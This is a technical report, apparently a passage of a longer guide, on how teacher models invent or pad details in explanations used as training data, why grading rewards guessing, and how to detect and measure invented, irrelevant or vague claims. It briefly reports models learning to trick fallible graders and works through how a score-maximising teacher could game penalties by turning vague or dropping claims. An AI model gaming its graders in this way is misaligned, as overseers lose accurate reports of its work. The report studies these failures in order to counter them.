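Preference training may also encourage detail. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer, often using a reward model that predicts their choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, citing earlier work, that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. A plausible fabrication can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

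However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, particularly conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both accounts can be true, because annotators will often recognise a popular myth, but few would know whether 22 mm of rain fell on a given Tuesday.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's answers to a set of health questions averaged 3,311 characters, up from 2,676 for GPT-5.2, while its overall score fell slightly. GPT-5.4 was also worse at asking for context when information might be missing. The longer answers may be unrelated to that weakness, but together they could lead a teacher model to fill its explanations with vague or invented details.

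The operator can test the prompt by asking for one sentence, then for 150 words, and counting the invented claims in each version. If the longer explanations contain most of them, the length requirement is probably the cause.

The preference test needs a judge model, or a reward model if the operator has access to one. The model first compares the sound bike-share explanation with a copy that also mentions 22 mm of rain. It then compares the same explanation with a copy that adds a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the model prefers both longer copies, it probably favours length. If it prefers only the copy with the rainfall figure, it probably favours specific-sounding evidence.

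### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues also ask why invention survives the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove it. Their answer is that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$E[\text{guess}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

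Abstaining scores 0, so guessing wins whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance, beats an honest admission.

A penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer changes the choice:

$$E[\text{guess}] = p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence $t$, the grader sets $L = t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

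A small penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short account for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Applying the penalties to those percentages gives these scores per 100 questions:

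| Penalty per error | Guess only above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The table's scores are calculated as if both models give the same answers whatever the penalty, though a model told the rule might abstain more. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question.

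"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10 using a guide under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Benchmarks influence training because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. This later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, includes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers,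 so a developer who selected methods by accuracy alone would have rejected this method.

Training can also reward guesses directly. The GPT-5 System Card says that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because they earn a high reward when they succeed.

The same incentive applies to a pipeline that selects explanations. A filter that checks only the final answer does not penalize an invented cause such as rain. A judge model that must decide whether a text "explains the fall" may reject "the record shows no cause", even when that is correct. To test the filter, the operator can take 20 records that contain no reason and submit two explanations of each, one that says the record gives no cause and one that invents a cause. If most of the explanations that pass are invented, the filter is selecting for guesses, even if the teacher is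 careful.

The operator needs to test the teacher separately, by adding a scoring rule to its prompt that gives 1 point for a supported cause, minus 3 for an unsupported one, and 0 for "the record shows no cause". If the teacher then invents far fewer causes, it could already distinguish well-supported causes from poorly supported ones and had been guessing anyway.

### Large penalties and vague answers

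Besides guessing or abstaining, a model can give a broader answer. Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second is much more likely to be right but much less useful. They think a model should ideally give the most useful response in which it has at least confidence $t$. As $t$ rises, that response will often become broader.

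A constructed calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose the teacher could name a specific cause that has a 60% chance of being right and is worth 1 point. It could also write that "various factors reduced demand", which has a 99% chance of being right and earns 0.3 points from a lenient grader. With a penalty of $L$ for errors, the expected scores are

$$E[\text{specific}] = 0.6 - 0.4L \qquad E[\text{vague}] = 0.297 - 0.01L$$

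Naming the specific cause scores highest while the penalty $L$ is below about 0.78. Above that, the vague sentence scores highest until $L$ reaches almost 30, when abstaining overtakes it. If an operator set a penalty of 3 in response to invented rain, a teacher that maximised its score would therefore write vague explanations.

Which answer scores best depends on how much credit the vague sentence earns. If it earned a full point, it would score best even with no penalty for invention, since 0.99 exceeds 0.6. If it earned nothing, it would never score higher than abstaining. Penalties for invention therefore work only if the grader also gives no credit for vagueness.

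Grading a whole explanation at once can also encourage teachers to leave out important claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose an explanation makes six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all six are true is about 74%, just under a 75% threshold. Dropping any one claim raises it to 77%, so the teacher gains by cutting a claim, even the one the explanation depends on. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this.

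### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, stores associations between words and has no representation of the world. It must always produce a continuation, so where its training data is thin, it fills the gap with coherent text. Its token probabilities measure how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. On this view, better grading changes the style of the inventions but cannot remove their cause.

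Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails. They report that it achieved perfect abstention precision and blocked every false answer, which they take as evidence that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination.

The two sides disagree less about why models invent details than the reply suggests. Kalai and colleagues also trace invention to the statistics of pretraining, and use incentives mainly to explain why it persists. But they deny that it is inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

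The claim that a transformer cannot tell when to abstain looks too strong. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions. Its rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its rate of right answers was only 2 points lower. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but random abstentions would have removed far more right answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this a learned pattern, not knowledge, but a learned pattern is enough for a developer choosing training targets if the model abstains in the right cases. The success of an outside check also does not rule out other methods.

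They have better reason to doubt that trained abstention will last. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that inputs were missing, yet GPT-5.2 answered questions about absent images in more than half of cases, even under lenient prompts. An operator has good reason both to stop rewarding guesses and to check the results without relying on the teacher. For the bike-share set, a short program can compare every station count with the record, but it can't determine whether the closures caused the fall.

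## Detecting invented and irrelevant details

A program can check simple counts in an explanation, but a person or a model must check most other claims. Either can easily overlook an invented detail among correct ones when judging the whole text at once, so checking each claim separately is safer. The bike-share figures in this section are made up for illustration.

### Checking one claim at a time

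Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give a judge model a source text and an explanation. Their procedure would suit any explanation that has a source:

1. **Split** the explanation into atomic claims.
2. **Search** the source for a passage that bears on each claim.
3. **Label** the claim *supported* if the source states or entails it, *contradicted* if the source is incompatible with it, and otherwise *unsupported*.
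4. **Quote** the exact passage for every supported or contradicted claim.

A judge who labels a claim unsupported doesn't need to quote the record, because there is no passage to quote. Requiring quotations for the other two labels makes it harder for a judge to accept a claim just because it sounds plausible, and a program can check that the quoted words occur in the record. But a quotation can be accurate and still not justify the label. For example, "Trips: −40%" is in the record, but it doesn't support the claim that rain caused the drop.

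Training targets need a fourth label, *general knowledge*, for claims such as "rain discourages cycling", which the standard accepts even though the record contains nothing to quote for them. A person should review a sample of the claims the judge labels this way, because almost any claim could pass under this label.

Models are good at splitting text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one matched the response, 397 made sense on their own, and the model had missed only three claims. A model may still hide an error by rewording a claim, for instance by changing "almost half the stations" to "31 of 80 stations". The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore requires the model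 to copy claims word for word.

The right point to stop splitting is less clear. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. This splits into one claim per state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". Stopping too early is probably the worse mistake. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was accepting a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. "A burst water main closed 31 stations" could be accepted this way, because the record confirms the number of stations but not the cause. A workable rule is to split until no part of a claim could get a different label from the rest.

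### Deleting claims to test relevance

Under the standard, a claim is irrelevant if removing it would not weaken the explanation. The reader tests each claim by deleting it, checking whether the explanation is weaker, and restoring it before testing the next. A judge model can run the same test by comparing the full and shortened versions without being told which is the original.

Deleting a detail can show whether it is relevant to an explanation. One explanation blames station closures and then mentions unlocking bikes by phone. The phone sentence is irrelevant because the explanation works just as well without it, whereas deleting the closures removes the only reason given. The rain in the invented explanation also counts as relevant, because without it only "trips fell 40%" remains. Since this test doesn't catch invented details like the rain, it cannot replace checking the explanation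 against the record.

Deleting one claim at a time can also mislead when two claims make the same point. If an explanation mentions both "31 of 80 stations" and "about 39% of the network", deleting either one loses little, but deleting both removes the reason. The reader should therefore delete all the apparently irrelevant claims together as a final check.

### Assertion risk and confabulated token coverage

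Lek and colleagues turn the claim labels into two measures:

$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims} + \text{contradicted claims}}{\text{all assessed claims}}$$

$$\text{confabulated token coverage} = \frac{\text{tokens in unsupported or contradicted claims}}{\text{all tokens in the explanation}}$$

They developed these for explanations of a model's internal activations, where four publicly released systems all had an assertion risk above 75%. This report does not treat a claim as unsupported if it passes as general knowledge.

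The invented explanation reads "Trips fell 40% because of heavy rain. The city's weather report recorded 22 mm." Counting words instead of tokens keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Claim | Label | Words that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Trips fell 40% | Supported | 3 |
| It rained heavily | Unsupported | 2 ("heavy rain") |
| The rain caused the fall | Unsupported | 2 ("because of") |
| The city's weather report recorded 22 mm | Unsupported | 7 |

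Three of the four claims are unsupported, so the assertion risk is 75%. They take up 11 of the 14 words, so the coverage is about 79%.

Both results depend on the annotator's choices. Counting the existence of a weather report as a separate claim would raise the risk to 80%. Assigning the whole first sentence to the claim about cause would raise the coverage to 100%. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) marks errors much more narrowly in about 156,000 texts about images. For an object that isn't in the picture, it marks only the word that names the object. Its captions average 57.5 words, with 2.7 (about 5%) marked. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if the annotators followed the same rule.

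Padding also lowers both measures. If the teacher added the ten-word sentence about unlocking bikes by phone to the rain explanation, assertion risk would fall from 75% to 60% and coverage from 79% to 46%, even though every invented claim would remain. An operator should also report the number of invented claims per explanation, which padding can't reduce.

### People, classifiers, judge models and search

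*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on 900 model-written answers to factual questions. Human annotators marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted a short reference answer or contained a false specific claim. The judge models received either this rule or a stricter one that also counted anything missing from the reference as hallucinated. The table gives each checker's agreement with the human labels as kappa, with ranges across the three models that wrote the answers.

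| Checker | Kappa, same rule as annotators | Kappa, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator (300 answers) | 0.81 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.22 to 0.62 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Entailment classifier | – | 0.03 to 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 did badly under the stricter rule because it flagged true additions that the annotators accepted. Flagging such additions is often right for training targets, since the student has no source for them. But the stricter rule also rejects general knowledge, so neither prompt matches the standard used here. An operator has to write that standard into the prompt and test it on hand-labelled explanations.

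Human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any automated checker agreed with them, but they are slow and sometimes miss errors. If two annotators each spent five minutes on every explanation, they would need 50 hours in total for 300 explanations and nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

**Entailment classifiers** are models trained to decide whether one text implies another. They usually take little compute to run. Nearly everything flagged by the one in the table, which has 11 billion parameters, was a false alarm. The test was harsh because nearly any full sentence says more than a short reference answer. A classifier would probably do better with a complete bike-share record, but it would still tend to reject sound inferences that rely on general knowledge.

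**Judge models** vary widely in how accurately they identify faults. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets and asked models to name the main fault in each. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters analysed 42–60% of cases correctly, and the strongest models tested, including GPT-4o, analysed about two thirds correctly. The judges were told that each output was faulty and had a reference answer, so finding faults in unlabelled explanations could be harder.

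More recent judges have been tested more thoroughly on detection itself. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and write no text. One test used 2,675 responses, some written from structured data, in which annotators had marked content that the source contradicted or did not support. Sensitivity is the share of faulty responses that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes.

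| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.1% | 68.5% |
| Specificity | 71.2% | 96.8% |
| Average of the two | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Cost per 10,000 responses | about $41 | about $0.34 |

The averages are the same, but GPT-6 Sol raises many false alarms and Perplexity Decider misses almost a third of the faults. (The costs are scaled up from the 2,675 responses.) The results can't be compared directly with those of Chirkova and colleagues, because the tasks differ. But the results show that a strong judge from late 2026 still makes too many errors for an operator to trust its raw count.

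GPT-6 Sol may be somewhat better than its specificity suggests, because some of its false alarms could be real faults that the benchmark's annotators missed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looks into this possibility by having people review the verdicts of two other judge models.

A judge's stated confidence is only a rough guide to its errors. Across the five kinds of fault that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Letting a judge reason before it answers can make its confidence a worse guide. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning usually raised overall accuracy but pushed confidence in wrong verdicts close to certainty. With reasoning, a fine-tuned detector with 8 billion parameters caught 82.9% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 17.3%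 of sound answers. When the researchers tightened its threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 35.4%. Judges generally did better without reasoning at such strict limits.

Agreement between judges depends on how clear the question is. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the same verdict on 97.7% of simple factual answers, although Gemini declined to label nearly 30% of the questions. Running Claude and Gemini on 200 items cost about $150, far more per item than in Liu and colleagues' test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports much less agreement on a harder question, whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. On the same 10,276 cases, the measured rate of acknowledgment was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on which of three detectors was used.

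**Search-based fact checking** checks claims against evidence from Wikipedia or the web. It can fail on a true claim, even when the checker reasons well, because the search misses the right page. It can also approve a claim for which the student has no source, such as the 22 mm. Search is best reserved for claims labelled general knowledge, such as whether rain usually reduces cycling.

For the bike-share set, a judge model with the record in its prompt is probably the best automated checker, as long as people check a random sample of its verdicts.

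### An audit prompt for text meant for training

In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (ByteDance, July 2026), Chen, Deng and colleagues used a judge model to audit reasoning traces before training a student model on them. The student's task was to expand a short image request into a detailed plan for an image generator. The teacher, a large Qwen model, saw both the request and a finished picture, and wrote reasoning that led from the request to a plan. The student would see only the request, but the traces could contain details that the teacher had read off the picture.

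Google's Gemini 3 Pro examined each of 172,208 traces in five separate calls, one of which checked for specific imagined details given without a reason. The prompt for that call requires a severity rating of none, minor or major, and a list called "unsupported_spans". Each entry contains a verbatim quotation of 5 to 30 words and a note on which claim lacks a reason. For example, Gemini should flag a bag of sweets described as open with a tear on its right side, but accept an open, torn bag if the trace includes the explanation that the request suggests casual snacking.

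Only 34.2% of the traces passed all five checks and became candidates for training. Unsupported specifics appeared in 71.9% of the rejected traces and were the only reason for rejecting 40.7% of them, which is about 46,000 traces, or 27% of all the traces the teacher generated.

These figures measure unexplained details, not false ones. A made-up detail passes if a reason accompanies it, which is sensible for a picture that doesn't exist yet. In the bike-share set, the same rule would accept "heavy rain fell, because spring Tuesdays are often wet". An operator could keep the severity rating and the verbatim spans but replace the test with something like this:

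> List every specific claim about this day that the record neither states nor implies. Copy the exact words. Giving a reason for a claim does not make it supported.

The prompt should require the judge to list every faulty span. With the prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, the judge lists only the first one it finds, which is enough to count faulty texts but not to calculate assertion risk or coverage.

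### Auditing 300 explanations by hand

Before relying on any detector, the operator draws 300 of the 10,000 explanations at random. Two annotators check every claim and settle their disagreements. They find at least one invented detail in 36 of the 300 explanations (12%).

Another random sample would give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the whole set. With a sample rate $\hat p$, sample size $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

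$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $\hat p = 0.12$ and $n = 300$, this gives about 8.8% to 16.2%, or roughly 880 to 1,620 explanations in the full set. The formula also works when faults are rare. If the annotators had found none in 300, it would give a range of 0% to 1.3%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give exactly zero.

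The interval accounts only for sampling error, not annotators' mistakes. If the annotators missed one in ten faulty explanations, the sample contained 40 faulty explanations, a rate of 13.3%.

### Correcting a detector's count

The operator now runs a detector on all 10,000 explanations. The detector's raw count includes false alarms and leaves out the invented details it missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its derivation.

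Let $\theta$ be the true share of explanations with an invented detail and $p$ the share that the detector flags. The flags consist of inventions caught and false alarms:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \cdot \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose that GPT-6 Sol flags 3,660 of the 10,000 explanations and has the same error rates as in Liu and colleagues' test. The corrected rate is

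$$\theta = \frac{0.366 + 0.712 - 1}{0.941 + 0.712 - 1} = \frac{0.078}{0.653} \approx 11.9\%$$

If Perplexity Decider flags 1,100, its corrected rate is also 11.9%:

| Out of 10,000 explanations | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,660 | 1,100 |
| Inventions caught | about 1,120 | about 820 |
| False alarms | about 2,540 | about 280 |
| Inventions missed | about 70 | about 380 |

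GPT-6 Sol's raw count is three times too high. Perplexity Decider's is nearly right, but only because its false alarms and misses happen to roughly cancel. If the true rate were 2%, it would flag about 4.5%.

The operator must measure the error rates on bike-share explanations, and could start with the 300 labelled by hand. Suppose GPT-6 Sol flags 76 of the 264 that contain no inventions, a false-alarm rate of 28.8%. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 23.7% to 34.5%. Using the two ends of this interval in the formula, with nothing else changed, gives corrected rates of 18.3% and 3.5%. This range is wider than the one from the hand audit alone, so the correction makes the estimate less certain here.

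Since the 300 explanations are a random sample, a better use of them is to estimate how often flagged and unflagged explanations contain inventions. Suppose the judge also flags 34 of the 36 explanations with inventions. Then 34 of the 110 flagged explanations in the sample contain inventions, as do 2 of the 190 unflagged ones. Applying these shares to the 3,660 flagged and 6,340 unflagged explanations in the full set gives about 1,200 explanations with inventions, or 12%, with slightly less uncertainty than the hand audit.

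The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the hand-labelled set is not a random sample. An operator might collect 200 faulty and 200 sound explanations because a random sample contains too few inventions to measure sensitivity well. Since the operator chose the share of faults in that set, it could not be used to estimate the share in the full 10,000, but the sensitivity and specificity measured on the set could still be used to correct the detector's count.

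The correction works poorly with weak detectors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and warns that errors grow quickly as it shrinks. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the raw rate becomes five in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative rate if the detector flags a smaller share of texts than its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative results to zero.

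The formula also assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, which may not hold after the operator changes the teacher's prompt. The new prompt might stop obvious inventions such as "22 mm of rain" but leave subtler ones that the detector often misses. If the operator kept using the old sensitivity, the corrected rate would then fall further than the true rate. To compare two versions of the data fairly, the operator needs to hand-label a fresh sample from each.

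## Measuring whether an explanation is too vague

A vague explanation can pass every factual check. In the constructed bike-share case, the only checkable claim in "Trips fell 40% because of various external factors that affected demand" is the 40% fall. The record supports that claim, so the explanation's assertion risk is 0%. If an operator kept the explanations with the lowest assertion risk, vague ones like this would be among the first selected for the training set.

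Asking people to rate the explanations may not help much. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a study of forecasting tournaments, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that people who rated forecasters' written reasons gave disproportionate weight to length. Their ratings also tracked forecast accuracy less consistently than scores from language models that looked for 60 specific patterns of reasoning.

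The measures below instead test whether an explanation helps a reader answer a question. The reader can be a person but is usually a language model.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's answer. The explanation's contribution is the difference it makes to the reader's accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(\text{input} + \text{explanation}) - \text{Acc}(\text{input})$$

The reader originally had to predict the model's answer, even when it was wrong. When a developer has the correct answers, the reader can predict those instead.

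The bike-share record includes the outcome, so the operator has to hide the trip count from the reader. Suppose the reader sees 100 records and, for each one, chooses between a large fall, a small fall, little change and a rise. It gets 60 right from the records alone and 95 right with the teacher's explanations, so the explanations raise its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

Much of that gain could come from the words "trips fell 40%", which the reader can copy. An explanation that gives away the answer is said to leak it. The vague explanation leaks the answer as clearly as the sound one, so it would score just as well.

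Some researchers avoid leaks by restricting what the reader sees. For this test, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses only lists of important input features, not written explanations. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) passed on only the first step of the teacher's reasoning for maths problems, because the full reasoning contained the answer. The bike-share operator could delete "trips fell 40%" from every explanation, but a phrase such as "demand collapsed" would still reveal the outcome.

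### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, keep the leaking explanations but score them separately:

1. Show the reader each explanation without the input. If the reader still predicts the answer, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Find the change in accuracy, with the explanation and without it, for the leaking explanations.
3. Do the same for the explanations that do not leak.
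4. Average the two changes, giving each group equal weight.

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of the 100 bike-share explanations leak the outcome:

| Group | Explanations | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +40 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |

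The leakage-adjusted score is 15 points, less than half the unadjusted 35. It is also unstable because the non-leaking group is small. One more correct answer in that group would raise the score to 20.

Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and 97% for sentence pairs. They do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. After adjusting for leakage, they found that the explanations still improved the reader's accuracy by 14.7 points on the commonsense questions and 4.3 on the sentence pairs.

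The adjustment can show problems that don't appear in plain accuracy. With one model's explanations of sentence pairs, the reader correctly predicted 93.7% of the answers, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead it. Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, which is another reason to be wary of ratings.

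However, a restated answer can still score well after the adjustment, since leaking explanations still determine half the score. When Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this on commonsense questions in *RORA*, human-written explanations scored 0.365, sentences that combined the question and answer scored 0.425, and sentences that only stated the answer scored 0.506. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was undefined for the bare answers because they all leaked, leaving the non-leaking group empty.

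### REV and the restated answer

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much an explanation adds to a restatement of the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

They train two readers to produce the answer. One sees only the restatement, $b$, and the other sees the restatement and the explanation, $r$. If the readers give the correct answer $y$ the probabilities $g'(y \mid b)$ and $g(y \mid r, b)$, the score is

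$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

The restatement contains the answer, but the reader does not see the list of options and has to work out which words are the answer. Suppose the reader gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 from the restatement alone, and 0.9 after also seeing an explanation that cold slows spoilage. The REV score is then $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to another answer scores below zero.

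The main test used 230 commonsense questions with explanations from four sources. Human raters ranked human-written explanations highest, followed by those from a model that was given the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV produced the same order, but its scores were close for the top two sources (0.79 and 0.78) and for the bottom two (0.58 and 0.56). Leakage-adjusted simulatability reversed the bottom two and gave high scores to plain restatements, which REV scored low.

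REV fails when the restatement makes the answer obvious. The reader can then predict the answer almost perfectly without the explanation, so even a good explanation adds little. On yes-or-no questions, Jiang and colleagues found that human-written explanations scored −0.038 on REV, while sentences that just stated the answer scored 0.147. The bike-share set would have the same problem, because any restatement would include the 40% fall.

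Jiang and colleagues' own measure, RORA, is designed to remove the leaked answer from the comparison. A small model identifies words that give the answer away, another model rewrites them to suit each possible answer, and the reader learns to ignore whatever changes. On the yes-or-no questions, human-written explanations scored 0.115 alone and 0.119 with the answer added, while restatements scored 0.043. RORA is therefore better at recognising empty explanations, but using it requires training several models.

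### Hard-negative separation

A simpler approach is to compare an explanation with one written for a closely similar case that has a different answer. Lek and colleagues call the other explanation a hard negative. Their example is the pair "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question of who lent the book. The reader sees the question, the two possible answers and one explanation, but not the original text. Hard-negative separation is

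$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{matched explanation})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{explanation of the similar case})}$$

Suppose trips fell 40% on a day when 31 of 80 stations closed, and 20% on another day when 18 closed. The operator removes both percentages from the explanations and asks the reader whether trips fell by more than a quarter on the first day. The reader gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 0.8 with the explanation that mentions 31 stations and 0.4 with the one that mentions 18. The separation is $\ln(0.8/0.4) \approx 0.69$ nats.

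If both explanations blame "various external factors", neither helps the reader predict the answer. The reader gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 each time, so the separation is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. This is close to the standard's test for vagueness, which is whether an explanation would fit a different answer equally well.

A vague explanation can still get a good score if the other explanation is specific. Suppose the matched explanation is vague and leaves the reader at 0.5, while the hard negative lowers the probability to 0.25. The separation is again 0.69, although the matched explanation contributed nothing. Lek and colleagues therefore also ask the question with no explanation and split the separation in two:

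$$\underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\text{matched}}}{p_{\text{none}}}}_{\text{matched gain}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{similar}}}}_{\text{mismatch penalty}}$$

If the reader starts at 0.5, the explanation that mentions 31 stations has a matched gain of 0.47 and a mismatch penalty of 0.22. The vague explanation has a matched gain of zero and a penalty of 0.69. An operator who wants to find individual vague explanations should look at the matched gain.

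The choice of similar cases also matters. Lek and colleagues look for texts with similar wording, then write a question that the two texts answer differently. They ask it with the options in both orders, in case the reader favours one position. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that takes less work to run, swapping explanations at random between worked examples in a prompt. This test is less demanding because a random swap in the bike-share set would often pair a fall with a rise, so an explanation that gave only the direction of the change could pass.

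### False details that help the reader

All these measures can reward a false detail. If the teacher invents 22 mm of rain for the day with the large fall and 3 mm for the day with the smaller one, the reader can use those figures just as it used the station counts. The following constructed scores assume that the teacher writes the same type of explanation for both days:

| Explanation | Probability of "yes", matched | Probability of "yes", similar case | Separation | Unsupported claims in the full text |
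|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant detail | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Invented detail | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 |

Separation detects only the vague explanation, and claim-level checking detects only the invented one. Neither detects the irrelevant sentence about unlocking bikes by phone, so the operator still needs the deletion test.

REV has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues note that it does not measure whether an explanation is factual and can give a high score to one that supports a wrong answer. They used it to score the reasoning of two older models on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and had a mean REV score of 0.92, while Google's LaMDA answered 59% correctly but had a higher mean score of 0.99.

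False explanations can also lower a reader's accuracy. When Saha and colleagues had a teacher deliberately mislead a weaker model, the weaker model's accuracy fell to chance. But a false detail raises accuracy when it points towards the right answer, and a teacher that already has the answer will usually invent details that point towards it.

### Readers that barely use the explanation

A reader with good evidence may ignore a false detail. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a question, the relevant passages, a proposed answer and sometimes an explanation. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, the model got 69% right without an explanation and 68% with one. When they replaced a key name, date or other fact in each explanation with a wrong one, accuracy stayed at 68%.

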